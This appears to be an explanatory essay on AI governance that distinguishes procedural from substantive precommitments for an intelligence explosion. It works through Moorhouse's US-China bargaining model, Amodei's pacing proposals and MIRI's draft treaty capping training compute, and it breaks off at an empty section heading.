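# Procedural and Substantive Precommitments for the AI Transition

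## Why parties might bind themselves before advanced AI arrives

A precommitment is a binding choice that a person or group makes now that limits what they can do later. Home insurance is an everyday example. The owner pays a premium, and the insurer commits to paying if the house burns down. Both expect to benefit, but only because neither knows whether there will be a fire, so an insurer would not sell the policy once the house was burning.

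Some researchers think governments and companies should consider binding themselves before advanced AI changes who holds power. They worry that AI could, within a few years, give one country or company enough of a lead to dominate everyone else, and that whoever ends up ahead will have little reason to bargain. As long as nobody knows who that will be, an agreement might be in everyone's interest. The parties could agree on outcomes, such as shares of resources, or on who will decide later and by what rules.

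### The intelligence explosion

The case for hurrying rests on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research and technology generally, so that decades of change fit into years or months. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue for this possibility by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Total human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. AI labour grows much faster because running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper every year, while the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends mean the number of AI "researchers" of a given quality can grow 25-fold in a year.

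Even growth like that barely changes the total while AI does only a tiny share of the world's research, but the effect is large once AI effort has caught up with human effort. Suppose each stands at 100 units. A year later, humans contribute about 104 and AIs 2,500, raising the total from 200 to roughly 2,600. Effort is not the same as progress, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think a jump of this size would be enough to produce a century's worth of technological development in less than ten years. They expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science advancing much faster than particle physics and drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments.

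The trends could also flatten before any of this happens. *When AI builds itself*, a survey by the AI company Anthropic of how far it has automated its own work, lists several possible causes. For example, training on more data and computing power might never produce good research judgment, or chips and electricity might run short. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, though it reports that AI now writes code so fast at the company that human review has become the bottleneck.

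The best outside evidence on how close advanced AI is comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speed estimate is very uncertain, however. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

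If the doubling is real, Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that research labour has sped up about tenfold. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods, so if only the methods speed up, they have to do so by more than a factor of two, perhaps by three. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. On a simple model that weights those two equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, which gives between fourfold and ninefold. Cotra then raises the estimate slightly because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and most of the speedup would disappear at the bottom of METR's range.

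None of this amounts to an intelligence explosion yet. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, which uses data up to May 2026, that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people. By September, however, the company's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

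### Why decisions could stick, and why there may be no time to make them well

Lock-in means that an arrangement becomes permanent or very hard to reverse. Ordinary politics is full of decisions that look final and turn out not to be: the losing party wins the next election, or a rival country catches up. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one party to dominate all the others, would close off most of those routes. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes the bad case as a single autocrat who can enforce parochial values on everyone, with no opportunity for exit. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

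Advanced AI could also make agreements harder to undo. The same essay considers AI systems that would enforce a treaty even against the interests of the government that built them. This is attractive if the treaty is good, but such systems would enforce a bad treaty just as firmly, even if every signatory had come to regret it.

Parties would also face many decisions that have no precedent. Nobody has a settled legal claim to the Sun's energy or to other stars, and the rights of digital minds, if they ever exist, are an open question. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to raise consequential, hard-to-reverse questions like these in rapid succession.

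To illustrate the pace, they imagine the history of the last century running ten times faster. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

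Technology would accelerate while people went on thinking and talking at the usual rate, which makes things worse than if everything sped up together. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the same hundred years of technological change with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Constitutions would still fix election dates. Arms control has been slow even by ordinary standards. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the US and the Soviet Union as proof that states can verify each other's compliance, but adds that the equipment and trust behind such regimes took decades to build.

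AI could probably help with the negotiating, too. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, and that people can leave some problems until they have better tools. But they make an exception for agreements to share power. An AI adviser can draft a treaty in seconds, but it can't restore the bargaining position the weaker side had while the race was still open.

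Another response is to slow AI down to gain time. In September Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, though *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejected an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which has been working on proposals for slowing AI. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to negotiate an international deal.

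A slowdown that includes rivals could allow time for later bargaining, but it is itself an advance agreement. Anthropic notes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, so the parties would have to bind themselves to those terms first.

### Too early or too late

Suppose two powers, such as the US and China, don't yet know which of them will lead. Each thinks it has about an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and each expects to end up with almost nothing if the other gets there first. If both are risk-averse, meaning that going from nothing to half matters much more to them than going from half to everything, both should prefer a guaranteed half to the gamble. In a simple numerical model, they prefer it by a very wide margin.

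As one side pulls ahead, the half that an agreement guarantees it becomes less attractive compared with what it could expect to take for itself. Once it is nearly certain of winning, it has hardly any reason to sign. For this reason, *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* concludes that the parties must make such deals "early, or never." A short treaty with a renewal date only partly solves the problem. If one side is stronger when the date arrives, the new terms will reflect that, and since both sides can foresee this, both have a reason to race for position beforehand.

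The argument depends on two demanding assumptions, that both governments believe one side will dominate if they do nothing and that they roughly agree on each side's odds of winning. A government that privately feels sure of winning will not want to settle for half.

Signing early also has an obvious drawback, because the parties know very little about what they are giving up. The Forethought essay distinguishes two kinds of regret. An owner who insures a house that never burns down has lost the premiums, but the decision was sound when they made it. Someone who gives up a claim because they never understood its worth has made a real mistake, which they could have recognized at the time with better information or more thought. The essay's example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling through hyperinflation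 and with no experience of equity markets, sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

In the two-power case, a deal is possible because neither power knows which of them will win. The deal is also dangerous, because the powers don't know what the prize will consist of or what they will later think it is for. If the second uncertainty were sure to be resolved first, they could wait, learn, and then sign. But a sudden breakthrough on one side could easily settle who leads before anyone has worked out what there is to divide.

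### Two ways to bind

The two powers can make a substantive commitment, which is an advance agreement on an outcome, such as an even split of future resources. Or they can make a procedural commitment, which is an advance agreement on who decides, by what rule, and how that rule can change. For example, they can agree now on a body that will decide the split later, along with its membership and voting rule. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises one existing procedural proposal, in which the US would pause frontier AI development for a month once AI crosses certain capability thresholds and call other nations together to draft treaties.

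A joint body only partly resolves the dilemma. Agreeing to one while the odds are still even secures a say for whichever side ends up weaker, and the decision itself can wait until people know more. But the weaker side might then be outvoted, whereas if the parties had agreed to equal shares, it would know what it was owed.

Both versions also need a way to make the winner keep its word. Reputational damage and sanctions will not be enough if breaking the agreement gives the winner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone who might impose them. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* discusses several remedies, including keeping the two sides' strength in balance as they grow and building a jointly designed enforcer run by AI systems. Its author is fairly unsure whether any of these would work, but is more hopeful than not.

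If the parties can solve enforcement, the choice between the even split and the joint body depends on two questions. The first is how well each arrangement would handle developments the parties didn't foresee. The most valuable resource might turn out to be something the treaty never mentioned, or a third country or a private company might take the lead. An even split between the original two parties would then leave out that resource or that new leader. A joint body could consider the new facts when it meets, provided it can reach a decision.

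The two arrangements also differ in how easy they are to manipulate. If a body had the power to divide future resources, each side would have good reason to fight over who sits on it and what it votes on first. The even split leaves less to fight over after the signing, though someone must still decide what counts as a resource and when the agreement takes effect.

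## What makes a commitment procedural or substantive

Most real proposals mix procedure and substance, so they are harder to classify than an even split of future resources, which looks substantive, or a joint body that decides the split later, which looks procedural. Some constitutional lawyers doubt that anyone can separate the two. Exact definitions make both problems easier to handle.

### Definitions

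A state of the world describes how every uncertain fact turns out, including which country leads in AI and how capable its systems are. A substantive commitment is a function F that assigns to each state s the set F(s) of outcomes that the agreement permits.

For a commitment to an even split, F(s) contains only one outcome, half each, in every state s. A ban on AI-designed bioweapons is much looser because F(s) contains every outcome without such weapons. The permitted outcomes can also depend on the state. For example, a treaty might promise two powers half each, but only a third each if another country has caught up with them by a certain date.

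A procedural commitment fixes the participants, the moves open to each, the rule that turns their moves into a decision, and the amendment rule. The first three make up what economists call a game form, which is a game without the players' preferences. For example, if three countries each vote for plan A or plan B and the majority wins, those rules are a game form. Predicting which plan will win also requires knowing something about the countries.

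A complete game form has an outcome for every combination of moves, including those where a delegate abstains or does not attend. The default outcome is therefore part of the decision rule, even if the drafters never thought about it.

The amendment rule matters for substantive commitments too, because a promised share is only as secure as the rule for changing it. Suppose a treaty gives each of three countries a third of the resources but lets any two of them rewrite it. Two countries can then take everything, so the equal shares last only if no two countries agree to change them.

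### Rules, standards and delegation

Lawyers draw a similar-sounding distinction between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines it by when a law gets its content. Lawmakers work out the content of a rule before people act, whereas a court or an official works out the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on "excessive" speed is a standard. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work every time someone has to predict or apply it. Rules are therefore worth the extra work for situations that come up often, such as drivers choosing a speed. Superintelligence would arrive only once, which is a reason to use a standard if we consider only the work involved.

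Both substantive and procedural commitments can be written as rules or standards. A guaranteed half is a substantive rule. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative design for a project run by a coalition of governments, contains a substantive standard: its draft treaty promises cooperative outsiders "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". A two-thirds voting threshold is a procedural rule, and a duty to consult members "adequately" before the vote is a procedural standard.

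A substantive standard implicitly requires a procedure, because someone has to decide what is fair. If the treaty doesn't specify who decides, the strongest party will probably do so.

The other distinction is between deciding now and leaving the decision to someone else. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999) study strategies that people and institutions adopt in advance to avoid difficult choices later. People who adopt a rule do nearly all the thinking beforehand, while those who delegate do very little and leave the rest to a trusted friend or an agency.

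Delegation is only one way to make a procedural commitment. Two powers that agree to negotiate next year, and to accept whatever they both sign, have settled a procedure without handing the decision to anyone else. Delegation also need not be binding. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit give one example of a person who plans to ask a wise friend for advice, and that person remains free to ignore it. They are concerned with the effort of deciding and the risk of deciding wrongly, whereas a precommitment is meant to hold a government to its word after its interests have changed.

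### Hard cases

A veto is procedural, but it also guarantees its holder at least the default outcome. Suppose two powers must both agree to any division of resources. If the default is an even split, the veto guarantees each of them at least half. But if by default each side keeps whatever it can grab, the weaker side can veto every proposal and still end up with nothing.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is harder to classify. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Over 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter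 #65*. The signatures don't bind any government, so the Statement only proposes a precommitment.

The prohibition itself is substantive. The condition for lifting it resembles a vote, because scientists and the public create consensus and public support by what they say and do. If these were facts independent of people's choices, like the temperature, the whole Statement would be substantive, with a ban in some states of the world and no ban in others. The Statement gives no rule for counting the vote, so it is unclear whether 70 percent of AI researchers would amount to a consensus, or whether an opinion poll would be enough to show public buy-in or a referendum would be needed.

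Until someone answers these questions, the ban works as what Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit call a presumption. A government can keep it in force without knowing whether the conditions hold, and whoever wants to lift it has to show that they do. Both conditions must hold before anyone may lift the ban, but meeting them doesn't oblige anyone to lift it. A one-sentence public appeal can leave all this open, but a law would have to settle it. The choice between a referendum and a minister's certificate would probably affect how long the ban lasted more than any phrase in the Statement.

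Company shares raise a different problem, because they usually carry both votes and profits. In Forethought's project, the US holds 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founding members together hold 15 percent. The plan reserves 10 percent for countries that cooperate, and later members can buy the remaining 23 percent. Member countries get votes and profits in proportion to their stakes. Companies can also buy shares, but they get only profits.

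As the companies' position shows, a country's share contains two commitments, a substantive right to profits and a procedural right to vote. The vote can affect the right to profits, because any coalition with the two-thirds of votes needed to amend the treaty could rewrite the profit shares.

The last case is a fixed rule whose trigger a panel decides. Suppose two powers agree that each will hand over half its AI profits once AGI arrives, and that a panel will decide when it has arrived. The panel chooses only between two fixed results, paying and not paying. But with that much money at stake, the choice of panel members could matter more than most of the treaty's terms.

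A backstop date can limit an expert panel's power. Forethought's treaty is interim, and permanent arrangements must follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. If members can't tell whether AGI has arrived, an expert committee decides, much as a panel does under Microsoft and OpenAI's 2025 contract. If the committee found that AGI arrived in 2030, the deadline would move up to 2035. Even if it never found that AGI had arrived, the interim terms could last only until 2045.

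### Sorting the parts of Amodei's plan

Amodei's November plan for AI legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a limit on how fast the whole frontier advances. Companies would have to assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, disclose serious incidents, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. These duties are substantive because they apply without anyone having to vote, although they mainly produce information for people who make decisions elsewhere.

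The testing requirement makes the government a decision-maker. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models, and that the government could block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk to the public were "unacceptable". "Unacceptable" is a standard in Kaplow's sense. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials don't make arbitrary or secret judgements. That process would contain most of the procedural commitment, including whether a company may continue training while officials decide.

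The speed limit is a cleaner mixture of the two. A company would have to wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The initial wait is substantive and any extension is procedural. The effect of the initial wait is easier to forecast because its length is known. Lifland estimates that it would delay an AI able to fully automate AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, though this estimate is very uncertain. Forecasting the effect of an extension would also require guessing what the agency's officials will want.

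Even the initial wait has a trigger, because someone has to judge whether a model is significantly more capable. Stanton describes Anthropic's own voluntary version as a 14-day wait after training each model, which avoids that judgment because it applies no matter how much better the model is.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises two methods that Amodei considered for the fifth part. The government could cap the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, or it could block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safety and security. Amodei prefers the thresholds, under a qualified agency, because they reward companies for making models safer. This choice changes the kind of commitment. An inspector could check compliance with a cap, with some work, but deciding whether safety has kept up with capability requires judgement, and whoever makes that judgement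 controls what Parekh calls something close to a licence to train.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives a reason to think the judgement would be poor. Westover criticises a scheme in which companies must convince outside auditors that a model is safe, and halt development if they fail. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the auditors would have no principled basis for their decisions and would face heavy pressure to let development continue. If that also holds for Amodei's agency, the thresholds written into the law would matter less than who runs the agency. The same worry applies to the "common limits" proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each lab would hold to these limits until it had reached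 a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

The plan has one more procedural element, which concerns who else may legislate. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting any federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies would then know the minimum the law could require of them, but not how much more states might add.

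### Ely, Tribe and the objection that the distinction collapses

This sorting assumes that people can agree on a procedure without first agreeing on substance. American constitutional lawyers argued over a similar assumption in 1980. US courts can strike down laws passed by elected legislatures, and critics have long asked what entitles unelected judges to put their own values above the voters'. In *Democracy and Distrust*, the legal scholar John Hart Ely answered that judges should mostly leave values alone and police the process. They should keep the channels of political change open, for instance by protecting free speech and the right to vote, and step in when a majority shuts a minority out. Ely compared the judge to a referee, who intervenes when one team gains an unfair advantage and doesn't care which team scores.

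Laurence Tribe, another constitutional scholar, replied the same year in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories*. He pointed out that the US Constitution contains some plainly substantive commitments, such as the abolition of slavery and the protection of religious freedom. He also argued, more damagingly for Ely, that even choices of process rest on substantive values, because nobody can say who should vote, or how much each vote should count, without some view of what people are owed.

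Protecting minorities raises the same difficulty. Laws against burglary are hard on burglars, a small and unpopular group, but no court regards this as a breakdown of democracy. A judge who finds such a breakdown when a law is equally hard on a religious minority must rely on a substantive judgment that hostility to burglars is justified and hostility to the religion is not.

Choosing a procedure can partly settle a substantive question, as the rights of digital minds show. If governments disagree about those rights today and leave them to a future convention, they still have to decide how many seats digital minds get, and no number is neutral. If digital minds get no seats, the convention starts from the assumption that they are not parties to the question. If each gets a vote and they are easy to copy, they could quickly outvote humanity. A more familiar version of the problem arises in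 choosing countries. Forethought concedes that its small group of founding countries is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends the choice as perhaps the only feasible one.

Tribe's argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who recommends a procedure by claiming that it is neutral. It is a weaker objection to the definitions, which depend on what an agreement settles, not on why the parties accepted it. Two governments can have opposite reasons for agreeing to one vote each, and neither has to know how the votes will go.

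A game-theoretic version of the objection does apply to the definitions. Given a game form, what the players want in each state of the world, and a theory of how they will play, one can calculate the outcome in every state. This gives a function from states to outcomes, which is what a substantive commitment is. For example, if everyone knows that at least two of three countries will want plan A when energy is scarce and plan B when it is plentiful, a majority vote between the plans is equivalent to a clause that prescribes A under scarcity and B otherwise.

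### Predictability as a measure

One reply is that signatories rarely know that much about one another. On this view, the two kinds of commitment differ in degree, and an agreement is more substantive the better its signatories can predict the result. For example, a vote is substantive in effect when everyone foresees the winner.

The prediction has to be about what follows from a given state of the world, since the state itself may be unpredictable. A homeowner and an insurer can't predict a fire, but both know what the insurer will owe if there is one. A coin flip is also a substantive commitment, even though its result is a matter of chance, because the parties assign an outcome to each side in advance and nobody makes a choice after the coin lands.

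One way to put a number on the remaining uncertainty is entropy, measured in bits. Suppose a vote has two possible results, and the signatories, even if they knew the state of the world, would give the first result a probability of p. The entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A vote with two equally likely outcomes scores 1 bit, one with a 90 percent favourite scores 0.47, one with a 99 percent favourite scores 0.08, and one with a fixed outcome scores zero. A serious limitation is that the score does not reflect the stakes. A government that would lose everything if the 1 percent outcome occurred will not regard 0.08 bits as close enough to a guarantee.

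Still, the measure is a better guide than a treaty's wording in some cases. A promise of "a fair share" sounds substantive, but it scores high when a signatory has no idea what it will receive, as may happen. Ordinary decisions in Forethought's project take a simple majority, and the US has 52 percent of the vote, so everyone can foresee which country will win, but not always what it will decide. The other members can probably guess the result of a vote on whether to buy chips from an American company. But when the American government hasn't made up its mind, or a new president might reverse its position, they have agreed to accept a decision they can't predict.

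Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or amending the treaty, require a two-thirds vote. If that means two-thirds of all equity, the US needs almost 15 points more than its 52. The other eight founders hold exactly 15, so if only founders vote, almost any one of them can block a decision. But the draft doesn't specify whether shares without votes count towards the total. If they don't, and companies buy 22 of the 23 points on offer, the US would hold two-thirds of the remaining 78 points and could amend the treaty by itself. The summary of the plan includes a separate requirement that would prevent this, that two-thirds of the founding members agree, but the draft treaty text doesn't.

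A country that had done this calculation might see the treaty as close to a fixed outcome, while one that hadn't might see it as an open question. Because predictability varies between signatories, it is an untidy way to classify treaties, but the variation is a useful warning. If one side can predict the votes and the other can't, the second side may think it has gained a say in the decision when it has only agreed to the first side's terms.

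Procedural and substantive commitments can also differ in a way that no measurement on the day of signing can detect. Suppose one treaty grants three countries equal shares of the Sun's energy, while another creates a three-country body that everyone expects to vote for equal shares. The two look the same on the day of signing, but only the body could later make decisions about a resource that nobody had thought of.

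## Agreeing on outcomes: resource shares and permitted uses

Even if everyone expects a joint body to vote for equal shares, its members can change their minds. A government that fears ending up with nothing therefore has a reason to want the treaty itself to fix the shares. Fin Moorhouse argues for fixing them early in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, which Forethought published in March 2026. The paper includes a small numerical model, and changing its numbers shows which assumptions the argument depends on most.

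### Moorhouse's model

The numerical model of the race between the US and China assumes that both are risk-averse, that they agree on the odds, and that one of them will win outright unless they share. Each would accept a guaranteed share somewhat smaller than its chance of winning. Their minimum shares therefore add up to less than the whole, so a deal acceptable to both is possible.

The US and China each control 10 units of resources today. The winner would end up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of what it controls, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning is worth 4 and losing 0. If the US wins with probability p, its expected utility is 4p and China's is 4(1 − p).

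A certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount a party would value as highly as a given gamble. For the US it is 10⁴ᵖ units. At even odds, each side's certainty equivalent is 10², or 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

Together, then, the two sides need only 200 units to be as well off as they would be racing. The other 9,800 are a surplus, which they can divide however they like. In general,

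surplus = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's certainty equivalent | Other side's certainty equivalent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split of resources suits both sides as long as neither has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning. A leader with a 99 percent chance will insist on at least 91 percent of the resources. The other side would accept almost any share, so a deal is still possible, but it could leave the leader nearly as dominant as an outright win would.

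### What waiting costs

The surplus would grow if the odds moved back towards even, but Moorhouse argues that both sides should still expect it to shrink. If they are rational and share the same information, they can't expect the odds to drift in any particular direction (the odds are a "martingale"), because they would already have adjusted for it. The surplus is a concave function of p (its graph bends like an arch), so it shrinks more when the odds move away from even than it grows when they move the same distance towards even.

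Suppose the US has an 80 percent chance of winning, and next month's news will move that to either 70 or 90 percent with equal probability. The surplus today is 8,409 units. It would rise to 9,353 at 70 percent and fall to 6,016 at 90 percent, for an average of 7,685.

The leader may want to wait anyway. If the two sides always split the surplus evenly, a deal today gives the US 5,789 units, while the prospect of signing next month is worth 6,091 to it. For China the figures are 4,211 today and 3,759 for waiting. But China can offer the US 6,150 units today and keep 3,850, which leaves both better off than waiting would. Moorhouse concludes that both powers should prefer an early deal even when one of them is already well ahead.

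The shrinking surplus overstates the harm from a short delay, though, because it measures how much better a deal is than racing, and a later deal would still divide all 10,000 units. If two powers at even odds wait until one is a 90 percent favourite, then sign and split the surplus evenly, the favourite gets 6,989 units and the other side gets 3,011. Before they know which side will be the favourite, that prospect is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 4,587 units, compared with 5,000 from signing at once. The delay therefore lowers the deal's value to each side by about 8 percent, although the surplus falls by almost 40 percent. Waiting until the odds reach 99 percent lowers that value to 2,052 units, and waiting until one side has won lowers it to 100.

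On these numbers, signing before the race is nearly decided matters much more than signing immediately. A government might reasonably give up 8 percent to spend a year learning what there is to divide. The risk is that a sudden breakthrough could take the odds straight from even to 99 percent.

### Which assumptions matter

Two governments may each overrate their chances of winning, but in this model it takes a lot of overconfidence to rule out every deal. If each believes it has a 90 percent chance, together they will demand at least 7,962 units, and there is still enough for both. If each believes it has a 95 percent chance, they will demand at least 12,619, which is more than there is to divide.

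That tolerance comes from the strong risk aversion that logarithmic utility implies. If utility is instead the square root of resources, which implies milder risk aversion and which Moorhouse uses in another example, the certainty equivalent at even odds rises from 100 to 2,550 and the surplus falls by half, to about 4,900. Two governments that each thought they had a 75 percent chance then couldn't agree on any division. If each government valued every extra unit as much as the last, there would be no surplus at any odds.

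The case for a deal depends heavily on how much governments would want resources far beyond what they control now. A government that mainly wants security and prosperity at home might have little use for a second galaxy, but one that wants to spread its ideology as widely as possible might value it highly.

The surplus also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser could count on keeping 1,000 units instead of 1, racing at even odds would be worth 3,162 units to each side, and the surplus would drop to 3,675. The argument still holds if it is somewhat uncertain that either side will win outright. If there is a 50 percent chance that neither power comes to dominate and they end up with equal shares anyway, racing is worth about 707 units to each, still far below 5,000.

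Uncertainty about total resources does little harm as long as the treaty promises shares rather than amounts, because multiplying every number in the model by a thousand leaves the percentages unchanged. This uncertainty can even be a reason to trade. In another of Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if resources turn out to be plentiful and 10 if they don't, with equal probability. Only Bob is risk-averse. He promises Annie 30 units in the good case, and she promises him 8 in the bad one. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's average falls to 44, but his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5 because he now has 18 units in the bad case instead of 10.

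A court might not enforce such a contract. In most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If a government gave every citizen an equal claim to sunlight or stars, most of the wealth at stake would not exist when the parties signed. If it auctioned the rights instead, as the US has auctioned radio spectrum, people could stake money they already have and spend the winnings at the auction.

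Moorhouse's basic case for these deals also assumes that they hurt nobody else. About four-fifths of the world's people live in neither the US nor China, and a treaty dividing all future resources between those two governments would give them nothing. Moorhouse argues that two dominant powers would still be better for the world than one, since people could compare the two systems and the systems could compete and trade. By the same reasoning, a larger group of signatories would be even better.

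### Regret

The remaining assumption is that the parties understand what they are signing away, which the Russians who sold their vouchers in the 1990s did not. Their government gave them equal shares, as promised, but also let them sell those shares, so ownership became unequal once sales began. The same thing could happen if a treaty gave every person an equal, tradeable claim to the Sun's energy.

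Moorhouse compares people in this position to children, who can't legally take on debt or sign long-term employment contracts because they may not appreciate what they are giving up. Mistakes would also be harder to repair than they were in Russia. Someone who sells a valuable claim today can still earn money by working, but that may not be possible once AI does most of the work.

Governments are better placed than hungry voucher holders, and they would lose very little by overestimating their own risk aversion when the odds are even. Suppose a government accepts an even split at even odds and later decides that it should have valued every unit of resources equally. It took 5,000 units instead of a gamble with an average payoff of 5,000.5, so it lost half a unit in expectation. If it had accepted half when it had a 90 percent chance of winning, it would have lost about 4,000 units in expectation.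 A government that misjudges its own attitude to risk therefore loses least when the odds are closest to even, which is another reason to sign then.

Misjudging the odds leads to larger losses. A government that thinks the race is even when it has a 90 percent chance of winning gives up the same 4,000 units without knowing it. The model also leaves out any concern about how the other side uses its share. A government might be content with half of everything until it learned that its rival was using the other half to build weapons or mistreat digital minds.

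Moorhouse suggests combining fixed shares with later decisions through safeguards such as caps, voiding clauses and staged renegotiation. Moorhouse also suggests restricting what owners may do with their resources, for instance by banning weapons.

### MIRI's limits on training

A treaty can also leave ownership alone and restrict only what people do with AI. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Under the draft, the US and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until someone works out how to build it safely.

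The draft limits the total computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must report their code and data to a joint technical body and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The body then monitors the run and can pause it. Smaller runs need no permission. MIRI's *Summary* includes a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training after a model's initial training. This ceiling is probably lower because existing models would stay in use, and companies could otherwise keep improving them.

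These limits are strict. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models above that level. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. People could keep using all these models, but nobody could train another at that scale. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they think a ceiling that is too high could be disastrous.

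They propose to enforce the limits through hardware. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Under the proposal, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a hidden cluster of that size would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But it could pass the post-training limit in around ten weeks, so the chip rule enforces the main limit much better than the post-training one.

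A fixed limit also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained with the same amount of computation become more capable as algorithms and data improve. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a training run at the legal limit would match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

To slow this down, the draft also restricts research, including work on more efficient chips and on methods that "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". It allows narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. The research restriction is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and compliance with it would be harder to check than the number of chips, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm with very little equipment.

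The technical body could also change the thresholds, subject to a veto by the members of an Executive Council, initially the US and China. In an emergency, its director-general could change them alone, but only for up to thirty days without the Council's approval. If the two governments disagreed after that, the old threshold would apply, even if it was outdated.

Leaving takes 12 months' notice, and during that year the departing country would have to cooperate with steps to ensure that it can't pursue superintelligence. The draft also permits targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail.

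Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this agreement doesn't exist today. The US would give up its lead, and everyone would lose some useful AI. They think the agreement would have to cover the whole world to work. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the US paused alone, and that someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the US and China stopped.

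### OpenAI's limits on capability

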